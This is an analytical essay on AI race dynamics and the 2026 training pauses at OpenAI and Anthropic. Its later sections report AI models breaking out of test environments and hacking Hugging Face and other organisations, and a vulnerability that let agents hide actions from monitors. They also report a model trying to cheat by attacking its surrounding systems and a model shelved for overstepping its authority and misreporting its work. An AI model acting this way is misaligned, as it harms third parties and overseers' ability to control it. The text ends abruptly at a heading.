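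Clark Gilbert argued in 2005 that when companies see a new technology as a threat, they become more willing to spend money on it but cling harder to their usual ways of working. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the business school ESCP's summary of a follow-up study of German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, reports only partial support for this. Managers who feared a loss redirected money only when they felt moderately in control, and managers who saw an opportunity could also redirect it if they felt in control. If Gilbert's distinction applies to AI, a developer could respond to a rival with enormous new spending without ever asking whether its own training schedule makes sense.

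Fear inside a company can matter too. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) found that fear shared among Nokia's managers damaged its smartphone development during its fall from dominance between 2005 and 2010. A study of one company can't show how common this is. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov found that the threat of losing knowledge can make firms' research less adaptable. They used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers expose some firms to a threat.

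*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on threat rigidity. It concluded that many researchers had applied the theory loosely, and that it remains unclear which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. None of these studies looked at AI developers, so threat rigidity is a plausible but not an established explanation of how they behave.

### Assuming that nobody else wants to slow down

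In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. For example, when nobody understands a lecture, each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understand, and so stays silent too.

AI developers could make the same mistake about restraint. In Grace's stag hunt, a company should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will. If nine in ten company leaders would keep an agreement to slow down, two leaders who knew this would be confident enough to hold back. But if each has heard the other talk only about winning, and sees only a 50 percent chance that the other will hold back, both will race. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that those doubts were justified.

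Distrust between rivals can be justified, because some would cheat. But in pluralistic ignorance, rivals distrust each other because they misjudge what the others want, so accurate information could remove much of the distrust. In that case, a confidential survey or a joint statement might help more than a penalty for cheating.

The claim that this is happening in AI is inferred rather than measured. To test it, researchers would have to ask leaders in confidence what they want and what they think their rivals want. Public remarks are a poor substitute, because a leader may emphasise speed to investors and caution to regulators. OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' safety standards shows that developers lack information about one another, but not that they underestimate how much their rivals want to slow down.

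### When rules look like handicaps

If AI development is a race, a safety rule that slows American companies seems to put only them at a disadvantage. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, as well as a race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. They also explored other ways of describing AI development that might encourage collaboration.

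American officials have since used race language many times to oppose regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article by two law professors, collects examples. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", calls for removing barriers to innovation and makes dominance its main goal. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, one lobbyist defended the ban by saying a patchwork of state rules would slow the country down in its race with China. Democrats have used race language too. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

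Arbel and Tokson argue that calling AI development a race leads people to overlook options such as shared safety standards, a measured pace of development and international agreements on military AI. They point out that the United States weighs costs and benefits when it regulates drugs, chemicals and cars, even though companies in those industries also face foreign competitors. In their view, people who use the race framing treat deregulation as a necessity when it is one policy among several.

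Some of the quotations support this argument better than others. Cruz offers a choice between innovation and European-style rules, and leaves out every lighter kind of regulation. But Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI, so he had at least thought of a pause and had a reason to reject it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. He may have compared these risks badly, but he did consider both.

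Some people may also use race language because they have considered regulation and don't want it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that AI companies and their investors moved from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about China partly to avoid unwanted rules and win government support. She thinks competition with China is almost the only argument that still gets funding from both American parties. If she is right, the companies see their alternatives clearly, but their warnings narrow the options that politicians and voters consider. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no direct evidence of the companies' motives.

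The comparison with the space race can also mislead when it omits part of that history. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the contest led to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as well as the Moon landing. He adds that reaching orbit and landing on the Moon were clear milestones, whereas AI improves continuously and researchers do not agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence. An official who takes the Moon landing as the model may therefore keep postponing rules while waiting for a finish that never comes.

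All of this evidence concerns AI, but it consists of quotations and interpretation. It shows that people who oppose regulation often talk about a race, though they might have opposed it just as firmly without the metaphor.

### Investors, researchers and dissenters

Competition can also change who makes the decisions. Investors who buy shares in a fast-growing company expect it to keep growing, and employees who hold shares lose money if it doesn't. Once a company has promised growth and signed contracts for computing power, a manager has to justify a proposal to delay its plans but not a proposal to continue them.

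Hiring could strengthen this effect. People who think a company is moving too fast are less likely to join it and more likely to leave, so those who remain may find its speed normal. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that leading researchers also like to work where the most exciting advances happen. They recall that DeepMind's concentration of talent in 2019 produced breakthroughs that attracted more talent. A developer that slowed down might therefore lose the researchers it needed to do safety work or to catch up later.

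Losing investors is a real cost of slowing down, and it is reasonable for a board to count it. The board could weigh that cost and still decide to wait. Competition narrows the options when the people who would have questioned the plan have left and nobody else suggests waiting, because the board then never considers it.

The argument rests on how AI companies raise money and recruit, and there is evidence against a strong version of it. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July statement, so hiring has not screened out everyone who is worried. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay even though it was raising a record sum from new shareholders at around the same time. Neither case rules out a weaker effect, since the most worried people may have left before they could sign.

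### How expecting a race can start one

Each government may prepare for a race only because it expects the other to. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, another sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that race language can create such a dilemma in AI, because each country's investment looks to the other like proof that the race is real. In the late 1950s, the United States similarly prepared for a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which did not have the lead Americans believed it had.

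*Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington security think tank CNAS, had already warned that the story of an AI arms race was itself creating new risks. Werner describes how this might happen between the United States and China. American companies say that whoever leads in AI will gain a permanent advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have strong reasons to catch up or to disrupt American development, and their efforts then give Americans a reason to go faster.

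As evidence, she points to recent trade policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024, China also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. But it is hard to attribute these moves to language. China was responding to export controls, which would have hurt it whatever Americans called them. The fund was also its third in a decade, so state investment on this scale predates the current talk about AI.

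One developer's technical progress can also lead its rivals to pursue the same approach. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Competitors turned to it, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

Once rivals have responded, the belief that there is a race becomes accurate. A leader who then says that others will not wait may be right, even if earlier talk and preparations helped make this true. The hostile reaction in the Global Times to American talk of slowing down suggests that mistrust can also undermine attempts to leave the race.

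### What players did in simulated races

Simulation games let researchers watch people make these choices. Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. The four teams are usually the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep some decisions secret. The teams work towards "radically transformative AI", technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll helps determine whether a finished system is safe.

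No team delayed deploying this technology over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew the risks well. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Teams playing companies often spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, while putting most of their own research into capabilities until the very end.

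Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Negotiations late in the game generally failed because too little time remained to find terms both governments could accept. Teams that fell behind sometimes attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from deploying first.

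Some teams did pause before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. In almost every game, at least one team also came to advocate for safety. But teams seem to have lost their willingness to wait as they got closer to the most advanced systems. This is discouraging if the AI Futures Project is right that the last months before advanced AI are the most valuable for safety work.

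The refusals to delay are weak evidence that competition hides options, since the facilitator had told the players directly that they could wait. The games don't fit pluralistic ignorance well either. In pluralistic ignorance, people want more restraint than they express, but the companies in these games expressed more restraint than they practised.

The teams playing governments showed narrow thinking more clearly. They struggled to invent effective regulations and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. Even this may partly reflect the game's rules, because any government limited to two policy actions per turn would have to neglect some issues.

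The games have other serious limits as evidence. The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the results of players' actions and drew the conclusions, together with a fourth author who had not run any games. They completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games and give few exact counts, so their claims that something was "rare" or "usually" happened rest largely on memory. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. Players had victory conditions to meet, and no real companies or lives were at stake. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, including those playing the Chinese government. No comparison group played with different incentives or without hearing about a race, so we cannot tell whether the incentives or the talk of a race made players hurry.

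### The case that race language is accurate

People may talk about a race because they are in one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh partly accepted this, saying that the language reflected real changes in strategy as companies competed for a small number of researchers and China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, a board would still choose to race after studying every option for a year. Developers' haste doesn't answer Grace's question of whether their situation rewards haste, but some of the models described earlier show how it could.

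Arbel and Tokson reply that an AI race has no finish line, because knowledge spreads quickly and no lead lasts. They admit that recursive self-improvement could be an exception, since a system that improves itself might extend its lead faster than others could copy it. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. If they are wrong, being first could matter a great deal, and AI development would be more like a race than they allow.

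Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded from their games that giving governments and developers more information would not be enough to change their behaviour, and that their incentives would have to change. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that the main problem is a failure to notice alternatives.

Arbel and Tokson go too far in claiming that limits on AI development are inconceivable to people who think in terms of a race. In 2026, Amodei, OpenAI and members of Congress all publicly proposed such limits. Trump and Sacks opposed slowing down, but they were responding to a proposal that everyone involved could see. Amodei thinks constantly about leads and rivals and still proposes to slow down.

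Competition may no longer stop people from considering a slowdown in general, if it ever did, but it could still discourage them from working out the details of a particular agreement. People can debate one form of cooperation for months and ignore another. Zvi pointed to such a gap when he asked Amodei about a pause that every relevant party joined. Public debate also reveals little about what happens inside companies that have not taken part in it.

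### What would separate the two explanations

Researchers could test the effect of race language. They might give two randomly chosen groups of officials the same facts about China's progress, the dangers of AI and the available means of verification. One group's briefing would describe a race, and the other's would describe competition in a global industry. Each official would list every policy they thought worth considering, then choose one. If the first group produced shorter lists, race language would be narrowing the options they considered. If both groups listed the same policies but the first more often chose speed, the language would be changing how they weighed the options rather than which ones they noticed. If both the lists and the choices matched, that would suggest race language describes the competition more than it affects how officials respond.

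A similar test would work with simulation games. Organisers could vary the victory conditions in some games and the wording of the instructions in others. If teams delayed deployment much more often when a shared disaster carried a larger points penalty, but behaved the same whatever the organisers called the contest, that would support the incentives account, at least for people playing a game.

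A confidential survey of leaders could help test for pluralistic ignorance. If the results showed that leaders had underestimated their rivals' support for restraint, and seeing this made them more willing to commit, mistaken beliefs had been holding them back. If they saw the same results and changed nothing, they probably doubted that their rivals would keep their word, or did not want to slow down in the first place.

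Changes in the law could provide evidence without any experiment. A company may say it cannot delay because American competitors would overtake it. A law that imposed the same delay on the company and those competitors would remove that reason. The company might still object, perhaps soundly, that Chinese developers would gain. But if it kept warning about its American competitors, it would be repeating an argument that no longer applied.

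The order of events can help show whether expectations of competition are self-fulfilling. If a government expands its AI programme after a rival makes a technical advance, it may be responding to competition. If it expands the programme after speeches about dominance, when the rival's capabilities and export policies have not changed, expectations are the more likely cause. Governments rarely publish the intelligence assessments behind such decisions, so historians may not be able to determine the cause until years later.

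## What have companies done when caution threatened their lead?

Several developers have had to choose between caution and speed, and their choices are more direct evidence than speeches or simulation games. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies to give themselves more freedom if rivals were less careful. Between July and November 2026, both held back training or releases, mostly for a few weeks at a time, while still selling their existing models and releasing new ones.

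### Safety policies that allow for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards they require. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic justified the change by considering what would happen "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on.

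Anthropic's revised policy still commits it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but it can stop waiting once it has used up its lead. With a two-month lead, it would wait two months at most, and if it were level with its rivals, it would not have to wait under this rule.

Both provisions are easier to defend when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, because the criminals will use the rival's instead. That reasoning doesn't work when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape, and a second poorly controlled model adds to the danger.

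The provisions could also lower safety standards from one company to the next. Suppose a third company releases a dangerous model with few safeguards. OpenAI relaxes its own requirements in response, and a fourth company with a similar policy then cites OpenAI to justify doing the same. All of them have followed their own rules, but standards have fallen towards those of the least careful company. OpenAI could avoid this by relaxing only the safeguards that no longer prevent harm, though outsiders would have to trust its judgement about which those are.

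### What the companies held back

Neither provision stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from slowing down later in 2026, when both had close rivals. These were their main decisions:

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason | Did an incident prompt it? | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | To secure its research systems and widen monitoring | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic suspended some evaluations and training environments |
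| 7 August–3 September | OpenAI | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and its release | Up to four weeks | Astra's hacking ability | No, test results did | Anthropic and Google passed Astra on some measures in the autumn |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | To repair its defences | Yes, a research model reached the internet | Google released several Gemini 4 models in the weeks that followed |
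| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; a successor came seven weeks later | Poor results at staying within its authority and reporting on its work | No specific incident cited | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google Gemini 4 Carbon |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | No, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Google Gemini 4 Neon |
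| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | Risk of misuse | No specific incident cited | OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | To give people time to study the model | No specific incident cited | OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds |

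Meta also delayed a Muse model. Like Anthropic, it had disclosed a break-in by its own model that summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It also reports Meta's statement that a configuration mistake during a security test had let Muse reach the internet and hack another company.

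### OpenAI's summer pause and the delay of Astra

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

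As OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to separate risky work more strictly from the internet and from other systems. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

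Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and customers could still use OpenAI's products. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, over a separate concern. On 7 August, the company announced that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model meets if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

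Further tests confirmed the concern. Astra found a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a file, even though the testers had chosen a browser with strong defences. OpenAI still released the model on 3 September (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026), but gave only a group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The release came 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI had published no earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were delay.

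It is also hard to tell how much safer the extra time made Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But these results do not compare Astra before and after the delay, and some of the improvement came from work that OpenAI had begun earlier.

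### The September pause and the model OpenAI shelved

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, despite the security work done that summer. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

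During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these serious weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. This is some of the best evidence that even a short pause can be useful.

How secure the systems became is less certain. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told both groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

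OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned top model, in late September. According to Bloomberg, the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it reported its work to users. A day after halting Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. At the same time, it extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The filters guard against misuse by customers, whereas OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved.

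### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. If he is right that no incident prompted the delay, it is stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up time than a pause after a break-in would be. A company that has just lost control of a model has to repair its systems anyway, and customers and regulators may demand it.

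Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety and related work. It had already transferred dozens, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. It began to require that staff train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted computers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The transfers could matter more than the six weeks, because the staff may still be doing safety work long after pretraining begins.

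The delay did not affect Anthropic's current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers lost nothing they already had. Small-scale research also continued, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for only part of the delay. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused model launches. Pausing a launch reduces the danger from outside users but doesn't stop Anthropic from using the model internally.

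For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will not use the model to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step towards the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

The wait probably sets Anthropic back much less than two weeks, because capability researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait would lose them the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old speed, and a 90-day wait would lose them 18 days. The loss is larger if new models speed up research more, which is also when a rival would gain most from not waiting.

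The rule's strength also depends on which models count as advancing the frontier. If Anthropic decides this itself, it could train a series of slightly better models and exempt each one. A law would need a threshold that an outside body could check.

### What they released in the same months

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the response as a rare case of competing developers agreeing on something critical. The two companies that did most to endorse slowing down, OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless kept releasing models that autumn, as did Google:

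| Date (2026) | Company | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, including Carbon and Neon |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| By 17 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

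Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's own list of releases. The count of four Gemini 4 models is less certain, because it comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan site. Several of the models, such as Sol, are cheaper versions that do not advance the frontier.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after its September pause began. A company can pause the training of new models and still sell those it has already trained, so the pause did little to interrupt OpenAI's sales, at least in the short run.

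A company can release a finished model and still want everyone to slow down, and both companies had mainly asked for common rules. But OpenAI's best public model kept improving despite the pauses. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, about five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. The pauses may have made that gain smaller.

### Could they afford it?

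OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. Its two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, 25 days is a little over a quarter of that lead, and Anthropic's six weeks are nearly half. The actual loss could be smaller because other research continued. OpenAI's could also be larger, because its biggest run was delayed by more than two weeks.

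OpenAI lost some ground in the rankings after it released GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the model on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) shows OpenAI back in second place by mid-November, three points behind Fable 5.2 and two ahead of Carbon. OpenAI had also cut the main prices for its top model by 20 percent. We don't know whether it would have stayed ahead without the pauses, but it remained competitive after them.

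Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay in an essay, according to WPXI. Investors may have cared less about the delay than about the essay's other news, that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Still, the delay did not cause the sell-off that a board might have feared.

Both companies were in a good position to wait. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model and had just completed its record share sale. OpenAI was near the top and could still attract investors. A company with less money, or one already falling behind, might find the same six-week wait much harder.

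Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Zvi accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

These two companies were able to delay for a few weeks without ruinous results. An executive in a similar position who says that any delay would be fatal needs to explain how their case differs. This evidence doesn't cover delays of months or years, which neither company has tried.

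### When a short delay is worth the risk

In response to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader named RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The reader supposed that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and 60 percent if another company does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out.

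The same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of finishing first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If a delay raised the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic finishes first from 80 to 82 percent, it would improve the overall odds as long as Anthropic's chance of finishing first fell by less than about 4.5 percentage points. If Anthropic's chance of finishing first fell by 10 points, the overall chance of a good outcome would drop to 68.8 percent, and Anthropic should not wait.

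The calculation depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals, which a competitor could just as easily believe about itself. It also assumes that rivals do not change their behaviour. If they used the time to improve their safeguards too, Anthropic could accept a much larger loss of position.

RogerDearnaley also guesses at why Anthropic felt able to wait. OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, and he thinks Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made distillation harder. If he is right, OpenAI's slowdown made it less risky for Anthropic to slow down too, even though the two companies had no agreement.

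### Did rivals follow or take advantage?

A rival that carries on as planned will gain on a company that pauses, but it exploits the pause only if it speeds up or otherwise changes its plans in response. Google and Anthropic overtook GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI's summer pause, but they had probably begun work on their new models earlier, and the pauses were too short for a change of plan to show up quickly in released models. To tell whether a company exploited a pause, we would need to know how much compute it gave to training before and after its rival's announcement.

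It is just as hard to show that any other company followed OpenAI's example. Anthropic suspended some of its evaluations and training environments the same summer that OpenAI paused, but it had just discovered break-ins by its own models. Similar accidents are enough to explain why both companies acted.

The response to Anthropic's November delay is clearer so far. A few hours later, Altman called for limits on superintelligence and pointed to OpenAI's September training pause (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to give up superintelligence if it would cost humanity control of its future. That is a much larger promise than a six-week delay, but it does not require OpenAI to slow down now.

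Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November but did not disclose the delay until the 30th, so its rivals could not have matched the delay earlier. In the models of competition where pacing sustains itself, each company has to be able to see what the other is doing.

Amodei believes companies influence each other in less direct ways. He asks new recruits to explain to the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those employers then become much more interested in the same practices. Zvi likes the idea but worries that recruits may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

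At least one company has copied a rival's precaution. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. That promise does not directly hold up training, and a rival may find it easier to copy than a delay.

### What outsiders could not check

The companies' own accounts are the main source for all of these pauses. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Someone else replied that a fake delay would be a serious scandal and that an employee would probably expose it. That is a reasonable argument against outright deception, but it is less reassuring if the schedule was already likely to slip, because nobody would have much to expose.

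Companies have also been slow to disclose what happened. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on its public statements might have thought training was still paused. Google's models hacked into three companies in May, and Google disclosed the attacks only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. If companies can keep quiet about incidents for months, outsiders will also miss occasions when a company had reason to pause and didn't.

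The table of restraint is therefore a biased sample. It contains the decisions that companies chose to publicise, nearly all by two developers within five months. A company that rejected a delay in a private meeting would not appear in it.

Better evidence could come in January. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety work is unfinished, and by then OpenAI or Google may have released a stronger model. If Anthropic extends the delay after losing its lead, it will have shown that it can hold back even at a competitive disadvantage. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to see the results of the safety work to know whether the company was ready to start.

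## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026, neither had a promise from the other. An agreement could make each company more confident that its rivals would wait too, but only if they all knew exactly what they had promised and could tell whether the others were complying. Researchers have proposed such agreements since at least 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 the companies began making their own proposals. American antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to, is an obstacle to some of these proposals but not all.

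### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, proposed a scheme they named coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone design a weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
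4. The developers analyse the capability and introduce precautions.
5. They resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the other three, developers sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or obey a law that requires them to pause.

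The choice of version matters because the scheme can reward careless testing. A developer that searches hard for dangerous capabilities will find more of them, and will have to pause more often, than one that barely looks. A shared auditor would remove much of this advantage by testing every company equally thoroughly. The scheme also takes effect only once a model has the dangerous capability, which is a bigger problem now that models have broken out of their test environments.

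### From the employee statement to the White House Accord

In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time, but that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone and the tools for slowing everyone down did not yet exist.

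The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If developers have been underestimating their rivals' interest in restraint, a public list of names from several companies could help correct that, although the list cannot show that the companies themselves would keep an agreement.

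Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for an actual slowdown. He was persuaded because AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then.

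His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of its board. Business Standard's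 *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not name a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while using very different standards.

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The Accord may still help the companies agree on pace, because they also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman has suggested that they could discuss OpenAI's proposed measure of progress as part of that commitment. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

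### The two proposals of 30 November

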